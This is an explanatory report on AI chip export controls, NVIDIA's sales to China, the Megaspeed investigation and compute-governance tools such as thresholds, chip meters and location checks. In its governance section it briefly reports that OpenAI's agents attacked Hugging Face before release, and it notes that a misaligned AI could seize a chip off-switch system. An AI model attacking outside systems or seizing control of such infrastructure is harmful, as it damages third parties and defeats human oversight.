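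NVIDIA's profit margin is a better test of competition than the number of rival chips on sale. Its gross margin in the quarter to October 2026 was slightly higher than a year earlier, and the company expects it to fall next because of memory costs. Rivals have therefore not yet forced NVIDIA to cut prices, and may be unable to while memory and advanced wafers are scarce. If the margin stays above 70% once supply is plentiful, that would be strong evidence that NVIDIA's market power doesn't depend on the shortage.

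## How do chip sales to China and export controls change the pace?

US law requires a licence to send NVIDIA's best chips to China or to Chinese companies elsewhere. These export controls have probably slowed Chinese labs, but the best Chinese models still trail American ones by only about half a year. The controls have less effect on the frontier itself because, while chips are scarce, a chip that China can't buy usually goes to another customer. They therefore change who has compute more than they change the total supply.

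### From the first controls to the H200

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. The rule covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, whose slower connections kept it outside the rule. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* amended the rule so that a chip's speed alone could trigger the licence requirement, which ended legal sales of the H800 to China.

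NVIDIA then designed the H20 for Chinese customers. It has about 15% of the H100's peak speed but higher memory bandwidth, so it is much better at inference than at training. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, and NVIDIA wrote off $4.5 billion. That summer the administration allowed sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

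On 8 December 2025, President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, if the US government received 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had previously refused nearly all applications to export such chips to China, and now judge each one separately. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the change applies to chips below set limits on speed and memory bandwidth. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within both limits, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips are about twice as fast as the speed limit allows.

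### What the November 2026 rule restricts

Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the controls on China tightened, as developers built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. Since October 2023, US rules had required a licence for chips sent to other countries "for" a company headquartered in China, but they did not expressly apply to a data centre that kept the chips and sold only computing time.

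On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on renting remote access to advanced chips. It took effect three days later as an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS collects comments. The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" throughout, as an executive order now requires.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to a significant amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's count of 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

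The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips to serve local banks and two years later wants to rent them to a Chinese lab, its owner must first get a licence, even if the owner had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face "future export restrictions".

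Suppliers therefore have to find out who their customers' customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the checks each foreign data centre makes on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping.

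One exception covers recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. The restricted company may use the chips for nothing else, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exception matters a lot to a company like ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops large AI models. The limit on use will be hard to enforce, since the same GPU can also train a language model.

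BIS will consider each licence application separately, so the rule isn't a complete ban. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not explained how it will decide, or what happens to a data centre that applies and gets no licence within the 90 days.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The rule's threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of a chip's speed:

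TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

As in Epoch AI's price-performance estimates, a chip gains nothing just by using shorter numbers. If a chip gets different results at different precisions, the highest one counts. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

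or roughly 750, the figure The Vanguard USA quotes from TechCrunch. The table gives the same calculation for newer chips, based on NVIDIA's published speeds.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 |

One Vera Rubin rack has 72 GPUs and a total processing performance (TPP) of about 10.1 million, so a data centre could rent out one rack without a licence but would need a licence to rent out two.

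That many chips, 750 H100s, is far too few to train a frontier model. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would need more than 50 years to match the compute used for Grok 4. But they could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, in about five months. They would also be useful for small experiments and serving customers.

A restricted company might try to rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several data centres. The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads, but separate ones each get their own allowance. Splitting chips across separate sites makes large training runs very hard, because the chips must constantly exchange results. It hinders inference much less, because each site can serve different users.

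### Five more countries, chip factories and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. In diversion, someone buys chips for a permitted use and passes them to a banned user. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports that identify the chips and everyone involved in the sale. Microsoft or Amazon can therefore expand more easily in these five countries than a local cloud company can. The remote-access limit also applies to American operators abroad, so they have no such advantage when renting chips to Chinese customers.

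Another part of the rule concerns chips that Chinese firms design and foreign factories make. In 2024, researchers found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI product, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and the new rule removes some ways to show otherwise when the designer has links to a country of concern. The rule also affects designers elsewhere. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that companies in Israel will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

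BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The rule would have divided countries into three groups, with few limits for close allies, caps on chips for most others, and a near-ban for China and other embargoed states. It would also have restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

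The replacement is stricter than the Diffusion Rule in one respect. The Diffusion Rule would have let a company buy chips totalling more than 24 million TPP (total processing performance) without a licence, over twice the new threshold, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But most countries no longer face a cap on the chips they can import for their own use.

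### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS may not have the legal power to regulate everything in the rule. According to WilmerHale, the agency used to advise that selling computing time was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. A data centre operator could argue in court that BIS would not have asked for a power it already had.

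BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already required a supplier to have a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable.

In early November, NVIDIA told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from companies outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If "business" meant computing power, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could have rented up to 4,900 of them to Chinese customers. Under the new US rule, it needs a licence to rent more than about 760 to those customers.

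Enforcement will also depend on the countries that host the data centres. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Those records could help BIS find missing chips, but they would not show who is renting the rest.

### NVIDIA's case for selling to China

Jensen Huang argued throughout 2025 that export controls were failing. He said that about half the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that they will write their software for Huawei's chips if they can't get NVIDIA's. Huawei could then sell complete systems to the rest of the world, and America would lose its influence over how people build AI. NVIDIA also argued that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead.

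Nvidia lobbied hard against limits on its chip sales. In January 2025 it attacked the Diffusion Rule as a threat to American leadership. Later that year it opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill. Huang met Trump five days before the H200 announcement. The timing suggests he had some influence, although other advisers had also urged Trump to allow more sales.

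NVIDIA's point about software has merit, because CUDA has kept most developers on NVIDIA chips for years and Huawei would benefit if thousands of Chinese engineers improved its alternative to CUDA. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's chips but went back to NVIDIA's after technical problems. That shows how valuable NVIDIA's software still was to a leading Chinese lab, and how much a lab without NVIDIA chips could lose.

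But selling H200s may not hold Huawei back much. Huawei made only about 3% of the new AI computing power shipped in late 2025, and its main problem is production, because its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses. A commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, extra NVIDIA chips add to China's compute without taking many sales from Huawei. China's government has discouraged purchases of NVIDIA chips even when they were available, so it wants domestic suppliers regardless of US policy.

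NVIDIA doesn't need Chinese sales to fund its research. Customers in China and Hong Kong brought in about $17 billion in fiscal 2025, 13% of NVIDIA's revenue. The company could lose all of those customers and still pay for all its research by returning less money to shareholders.

Trump still defends sales of less advanced chips. He called these sales "a good thing, not a bad thing" on the day BIS released the remote-access rule, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

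### Why some labs want tighter controls

Anthropic has argued more strongly for export controls than any other frontier lab. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks the controls preserve the lead that would let American labs slow down for safety. In April 2025 the company asked the government to reduce the number of chips that many countries could buy without a licence, and said that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. NVIDIA dismissed the smuggling stories as tall tales and said that American firms should compete through innovation.

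OpenAI has been less consistent. In March 2025 it told the White House it supported controls but wanted them to do more to spread American AI abroad. In August its CEO, Sam Altman, said he doubted export controls would work, since China could build its own factories or find other ways around them.

These companies also have a commercial interest in the controls, which weaken the labs' Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers during a shortage. Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given it priority over Chinese customers for chips. Because both sides have commercial interests, the labs' support and NVIDIA's opposition are weak evidence of whether the controls work or make anyone safer.

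Chinese developers, who have little reason to praise American policy, provide better evidence that chips matter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for his company than money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research.

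### How much compute do Chinese labs have?

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That works out to about 1 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone was using.

The true gap is smaller, because this estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If that median is right, the chips smuggled in that year equalled about a seventh of the stock that Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025.

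Nobody has published a reliable total for rented chips, but large Chinese companies seem to have used them to train AI models. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced NVIDIA chips in overseas data centres. If those reports are right, the remote-access rule could take away some of the best hardware Chinese labs have.

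Large sales of H200s would have the opposite effect. A million of them would roughly double the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. If effective compute grows 15x a year, one doubling equals about three months of normal progress (ln 2 / ln 15 of a year), which is a large part of a seven-month gap. The gain would be smaller if companies used most of the chips to serve customers.

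### Why the capability gap is smaller than the compute gap

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap was shorter in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was then about 5 points below the best American models on Epoch's index, which equals four to five months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The gap may be wider on some dangerous skills. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best.

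Chinese labs would be much further behind if compute alone determined progress. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp used less than a hundredth of the compute of Grok 4, and if compute grows 5x a year, a hundredfold gap takes almost three years to close. Chinese labs have made up for much of this gap with efficient training, published research and, according to Anthropic, millions of answers extracted from its models. Export controls on chips don't prevent this copying.

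The controls may still be slowing Chinese labs. The labs might match the frontier if they had as many chips as OpenAI, and they also need compute to serve customers and test new ideas. Chips last for years, and Chinese companies bought many before each set of controls took effect, so the full effect is delayed. Nobody can observe how the labs would have done without the controls.

The controls' effect on the race itself is even less clear. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where everyone knows who is ahead, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by its enmity with the runner-up, so a longer American lead should allow more caution. But if China sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back, enmity rises too, and doubling the lead adds no safety if enmity also doubles. That hostility would also make the international agreement that Lifland wants harder to reach.

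### Megaspeed and oversight at NVIDIA

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that obtained large numbers of NVIDIA chips, has become the main test of whether anyone can trace them. In a joint statement of 16 November, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said Commerce had begun investigating the company in 2024. Investigators asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025. In June, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation.

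The departments announced no charges, and Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* stresses that no one has established that Megaspeed diverted chips. On 23 November, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and will normally refuse licences to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason as a "significant risk" of diversion, a lower standard than proof.

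An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of NVIDIA chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. The New York Times later reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws, and NVIDIA says the Commerce Department had permitted it to supply Megaspeed.

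Accounts also differ on why Commerce's own inquiry stopped. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the inquiry stalled after NVIDIA's lawyer intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Justice Department asked for the pause. Both accounts could be true, and prosecutors often ask other agencies to wait while they build a criminal case.

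Huang resigned on 12 November, after news reports raised national-security concerns about his ties to Megaspeed's former chief executive. Nvidia's announcement gave no reason. Some officials alleged that she had worked for Chinese intelligence, which the Chinese government denies. MeriTalk reported that the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed and its former chief executive over possible false declarations about server purchases, but says the case is unrelated to espionage, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). Huang said he would cooperate with Nvidia's independent investigation.

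The resignation probably affected the timing of BIS's remote-access rule more than its content. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported at the time that the rule could help the department answer its critics, but officials had been working on it for much longer.

The case matters for export policy even if nobody committed a crime. The new rule relies heavily on suppliers to check their customers, and NVIDIA makes more money when it approves a sale. An executive with ties to a customer adds another conflict of interest, which a strong board should be able to catch. NVIDIA appointed its first board chair, Harvey Jones, on the day Huang left. But better checks at NVIDIA would cover only its own sales. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after NVIDIA decided to stop supplying it, and in the meantime NVIDIA's "no sell" list did not bind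 other suppliers.

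## Does concentration make frontier AI easier or harder to govern?

Concentration makes frontier AI easier to monitor, because a few chipmakers, cloud companies and labs hold most of the information a regulator needs. So far, governments have used this advantage more to hold back China than to make AI safer. The same firms can spend heavily to weaken or delay rules, but in 2026 they often worked against each other and did not always win.

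### Why regulators focus on compute

Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to monitor, restrict or direct AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for it by comparing compute with the other inputs to AI.

Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to supply someone, whereas anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it almost for free. Compute is quantifiable because a chip performs a known number of operations per second. The supply chain depends on very few companies, such as TSMC and ASML, so a government can track chips from the factory.

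Rules for AI chips can also avoid affecting ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. Their share of high-end chips must be far higher now that AI accounts for more than half of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, but a rack of GPUs is still easy to tell apart from phones and games consoles.

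A government could instead regulate only how people use AI, as it does with most products, but Sastry and colleagues think this would not prevent the worst harms. Thieves can steal a model's parameters, and illegal copies are hard to find because running one takes little compute. A model can also do damage before its developer releases it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

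### Which tools exist?

The table shows how far each tool had got by early December 2026.

| Tool | In law? | Does it work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training-compute thresholds | Yes, in the EU and California | Yes, if developers report honestly |
| Reports from cloud companies | US order revoked in 2025 | Yes, with cooperative customers |
| Chip location checks | In a US defence bill, not yet passed | Probably, but the industry disputes it |
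| Meters inside chips | No | Not yet |
| Remote licences and off-switches | No | Not yet |
| Tracking every chip under a treaty | No | Partly, but small hidden sites are a problem |

Cloud reporting is the easiest of these to set up. Providers already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this data as usable today. In one test, software that analysed power use, network traffic and similar signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

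The United States began to collect such information under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s). President Trump revoked the order 15 months later. The record-keeping in the November 2026 export rule is meant to find Chinese users, not dangerous training runs.

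Meters inside chips would let a regulator check a developer's figures, which no government can do independently now. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an H100. Each block counts down a usage allowance and disables essential functions when the allowance runs out. The chip has room for them, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough chips have the meters, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

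### Are compute thresholds a good test of risk?

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities are not dangerous, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission can also apply these rules to models below the threshold, and the Act requires it to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology (text reproduced on ai-act-law.eu).

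California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties, such as publishing how a developer manages catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The law doesn't make developers liable for what other people do with their models (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*).

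At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ cost about $140 million. Few universities or small start-ups would reach either threshold.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data and training methods can substitute for compute, and training figures leave out the compute a model uses when it answers. Hooker also found no justification for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over another number, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. At the time, she led the research arm of Cohere, a model developer that turned her essay into advice for policymakers in *The Limits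 of Thresholds*. Cohere had an interest in the outcome, but later events have supported much of her argument.

DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, at about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, falls below both thresholds. Reasoning models add to the problem because, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains, extra inference compute could raise a model below the threshold to the level of one above it. But a model at GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute.

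More efficient training also weakens any fixed compute threshold. If software makes training three times as efficient each year, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later. That is well below the EU's threshold and almost exactly what V3.2-Exp used.

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that they only have to identify which models deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes them as one tool among many, with capability tests as a supplement. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, argued that the best language models had always been those trained with the most compute. This pattern is no longer reliable, since GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. But both thresholds are low enough to cover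 the largest American models, so they still identify the leading labs.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts compute thresholds to make sure a few large labs talk to the government, but not for rules that impose real costs on developers. This distinction seems sensible because a mistake in the first case means an unnecessary conversation, while a mistake in the second could burden a harmless model or exempt a dangerous one.

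Regulators also have two aims that require changing the threshold in opposite directions. To cover only the frontier, they must keep raising it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶, which could be too many to examine closely. But to catch every model with a particular dangerous skill, regulators would have to lower the threshold as it takes less compute to train a model with that skill. Hooker's proposal, a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a fixed share of new models, helps only with the first aim, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous after better models overtake it.

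### Can a chip prove where it is?

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way to reveal whether a buyer has diverted them. A March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the US Commerce Department up to a year to impose this requirement. The department could choose from several methods, including inspections and electronic location checks.

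In an electronic check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server were in Singapore, a reply that fast would rule out mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

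Inspections are easier to cheat than electronic checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill calls inspections "periodic" and doesn't require surprise visits, so a smuggler could move chips back before inspectors arrive. A September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that electronic checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). These checks would show where a chip is but could not switch it off.

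Whether this is feasible has become a test of how far lawmakers can trust the industry's advice. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed his account. However, NVIDIA already offers customers a monitoring tool that can show which country a chip is in, so the basic idea works when the owner cooperates.

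### Could anyone verify a limit on training?

If several countries agreed to ban training runs above some size, enforcement would involve three jobs, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Inspectors would have to stop registered data centres from breaking the limit, make sure that new chips go only to those data centres, and find any chips that countries have hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with catastrophic risks.

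The first two jobs look feasible. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared computation to check that it gives the same result. If they were still unsure, they could cut the power. New chips all pass through a few factories, so inspectors could count them there and track them to their destination. Even if tracking failed, governments could halt production, because nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

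Hidden chips are a much bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. It looked only for large sites, so a government with inspectors and intelligence agencies would find more. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

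At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take nearly ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations and about one month to perform 10²⁵. A treaty could therefore probably enforce a limit near 10²⁶, since longer runs are rarely worthwhile, but a limit of 10²⁵ would be much harder to enforce. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so the largest run that satellites might miss will keep growing.

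A limit on training would still allow research to continue. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis finding that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could find every cluster that small. Innovations whose benefits appear only at a large scale would be easier to detect, and Gundlach and colleagues found that these matter most.

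Scher, whose employer MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence, considers how to verify a ban on some research. One proposal is to place full-time auditors inside the labs, much as American regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised something similar with embedded evaluators. But auditors can watch only the organisations they know about.

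### Do the firms write their own rules?

A concentrated industry has the money and expertise to influence its regulators. Even the standard case for compute governance came partly from the industry, since Girish Sastry worked at OpenAI when he led the paper that made it. The argument may still be right, but his involvement illustrates how few experts governments can consult who have never worked for a frontier lab.

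The clearest evidence of political spending comes from the 2026 elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. The network wants light national rules that would override state laws. It spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, an Anthropic-backed group that wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million.

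Leading the Future's best-known success was against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. The network spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million to support him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. His loss is weak evidence that money decided the race, because his side spent more. The spending against him may still deter other politicians from proposing AI laws, though election results can't measure that effect.

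The money was less effective elsewhere. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Leading the Future reported more wins overall, with 41 of its 48 candidates elected, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, but it had backed many candidates in safe seats. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. The Intercept's report, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), describes the groups as changing tactics after a backlash from both parties.

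Industry pressure can also weaken a bill without defeating it. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener in 2024. The next one, SB 53, passed after lawmakers narrowed it to answer objections. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. At least one lab, Anthropic, endorsed SB 53, but the final law relies mostly on developers' own disclosures.

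Two other California bills show why a lab's support for regulation can be hard to interpret. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. A lab might support these bills because it wants outside checks or because it wants the legal protection in SB 813.

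At the federal level, the White House Accord leaves companies free to ignore their safety promises. But some companies want binding rules. Amodei's proposed law would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals. Such rules could still favour large labs, which can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. SB 53 reduces this risk by exempting smaller developers from most of its requirements.

NVIDIA's record in Congress shows how quickly influence can fade. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the GAIN AI Act, said the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it before Congress left it out of the 2025 defence bill. A year later, after the Megaspeed scandal, congressional leaders agreed to put three stricter measures, including the Chip Security Act, in the next defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. On 3 December,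 the day the last committee chairman approved the plan, senators questioned Jensen Huang, who had returned as chief executive after an 11-day absence.

The defence bill had not yet passed, but Congress has approved one every year for more than half a century. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He made the estimate before the final approval became public. NVIDIA seems to have had much more influence when few voters were paying attention.

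### Can AI firms become too important to restrain?

Banks and investors now have so much money tied up in AI that strict regulation could hurt people outside the industry. If a regulator stopped OpenAI from training new models for a year, the company might lose customers and miss payments on its data centres. NVIDIA would then owe money under its guarantees, and lenders could lose confidence in other AI companies. Officials might therefore hesitate to enforce a rule even if they had the power.

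There is no documented case of a regulator holding back for this reason. President Trump said he rejected a slowdown because of competition with China. Short pauses also seem affordable, since OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in 2026 without a financial crisis. A lab that stops training can still sell its existing models, so most of the financial damage would come later, when rivals released better ones.

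The danger would be greater in a crash, when companies might ask for public money or looser safety rules to survive. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that progressive House members introduced a resolution in October 2026 against any bailout of AI companies. Nobody had formally proposed one. A bailout would also give the government unusual leverage to demand safety conditions in return.

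### Concentrated power is a separate problem

An industry can be easy to regulate and still hold too much power. If a single government project trained all frontier models, inspectors would have only one organisation to watch. But whoever controlled the project could use its unmatched abilities against political opponents or other countries. Fifty competing labs would be harder to inspect, but none of them could dominate the rest so easily.

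Compute governance can shift power from companies to governments. Foster plans to propose a law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could operate. This would disable smuggled chips, whereas a location check can only find them. But if the requirement applied abroad, the US government could threaten to switch off a hospital's or an ally's computers during an unrelated dispute. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or a misaligned AI could take over such a system.

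One way to spread this power is to require several parties, such as a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body, to approve a large training run. A chip would start work only after receiving a cryptographic signature from each of them. Nuclear weapons have similar locks that need more than one authorised person. But every party would have a veto, and could use it to block competitors of a company it favoured.

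Sastry and colleagues also recommend legal safeguards, including court review, public reports, whistleblower protection and a review of the controls at least once a year. They would exempt consumer devices and small-scale computing from the controls. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but they depend on courts and legislatures that can stand up to the government, so they offer little protection in an authoritarian state.

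### Will governments use their advantage in time?

Export controls on China, which the United States has kept despite NVIDIA's objections, are the best evidence that governments will use their control over chips. The US government has been much less consistent about safety, as Biden's short-lived reporting order shows. The records and location checks for enforcing export controls could later support a safety agreement, but China is unlikely to trust a system that America built to hold it back.

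No single government controls every important company, since the supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The Match Act, a measure in the US defence bill, would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Cooperation would be expensive for the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

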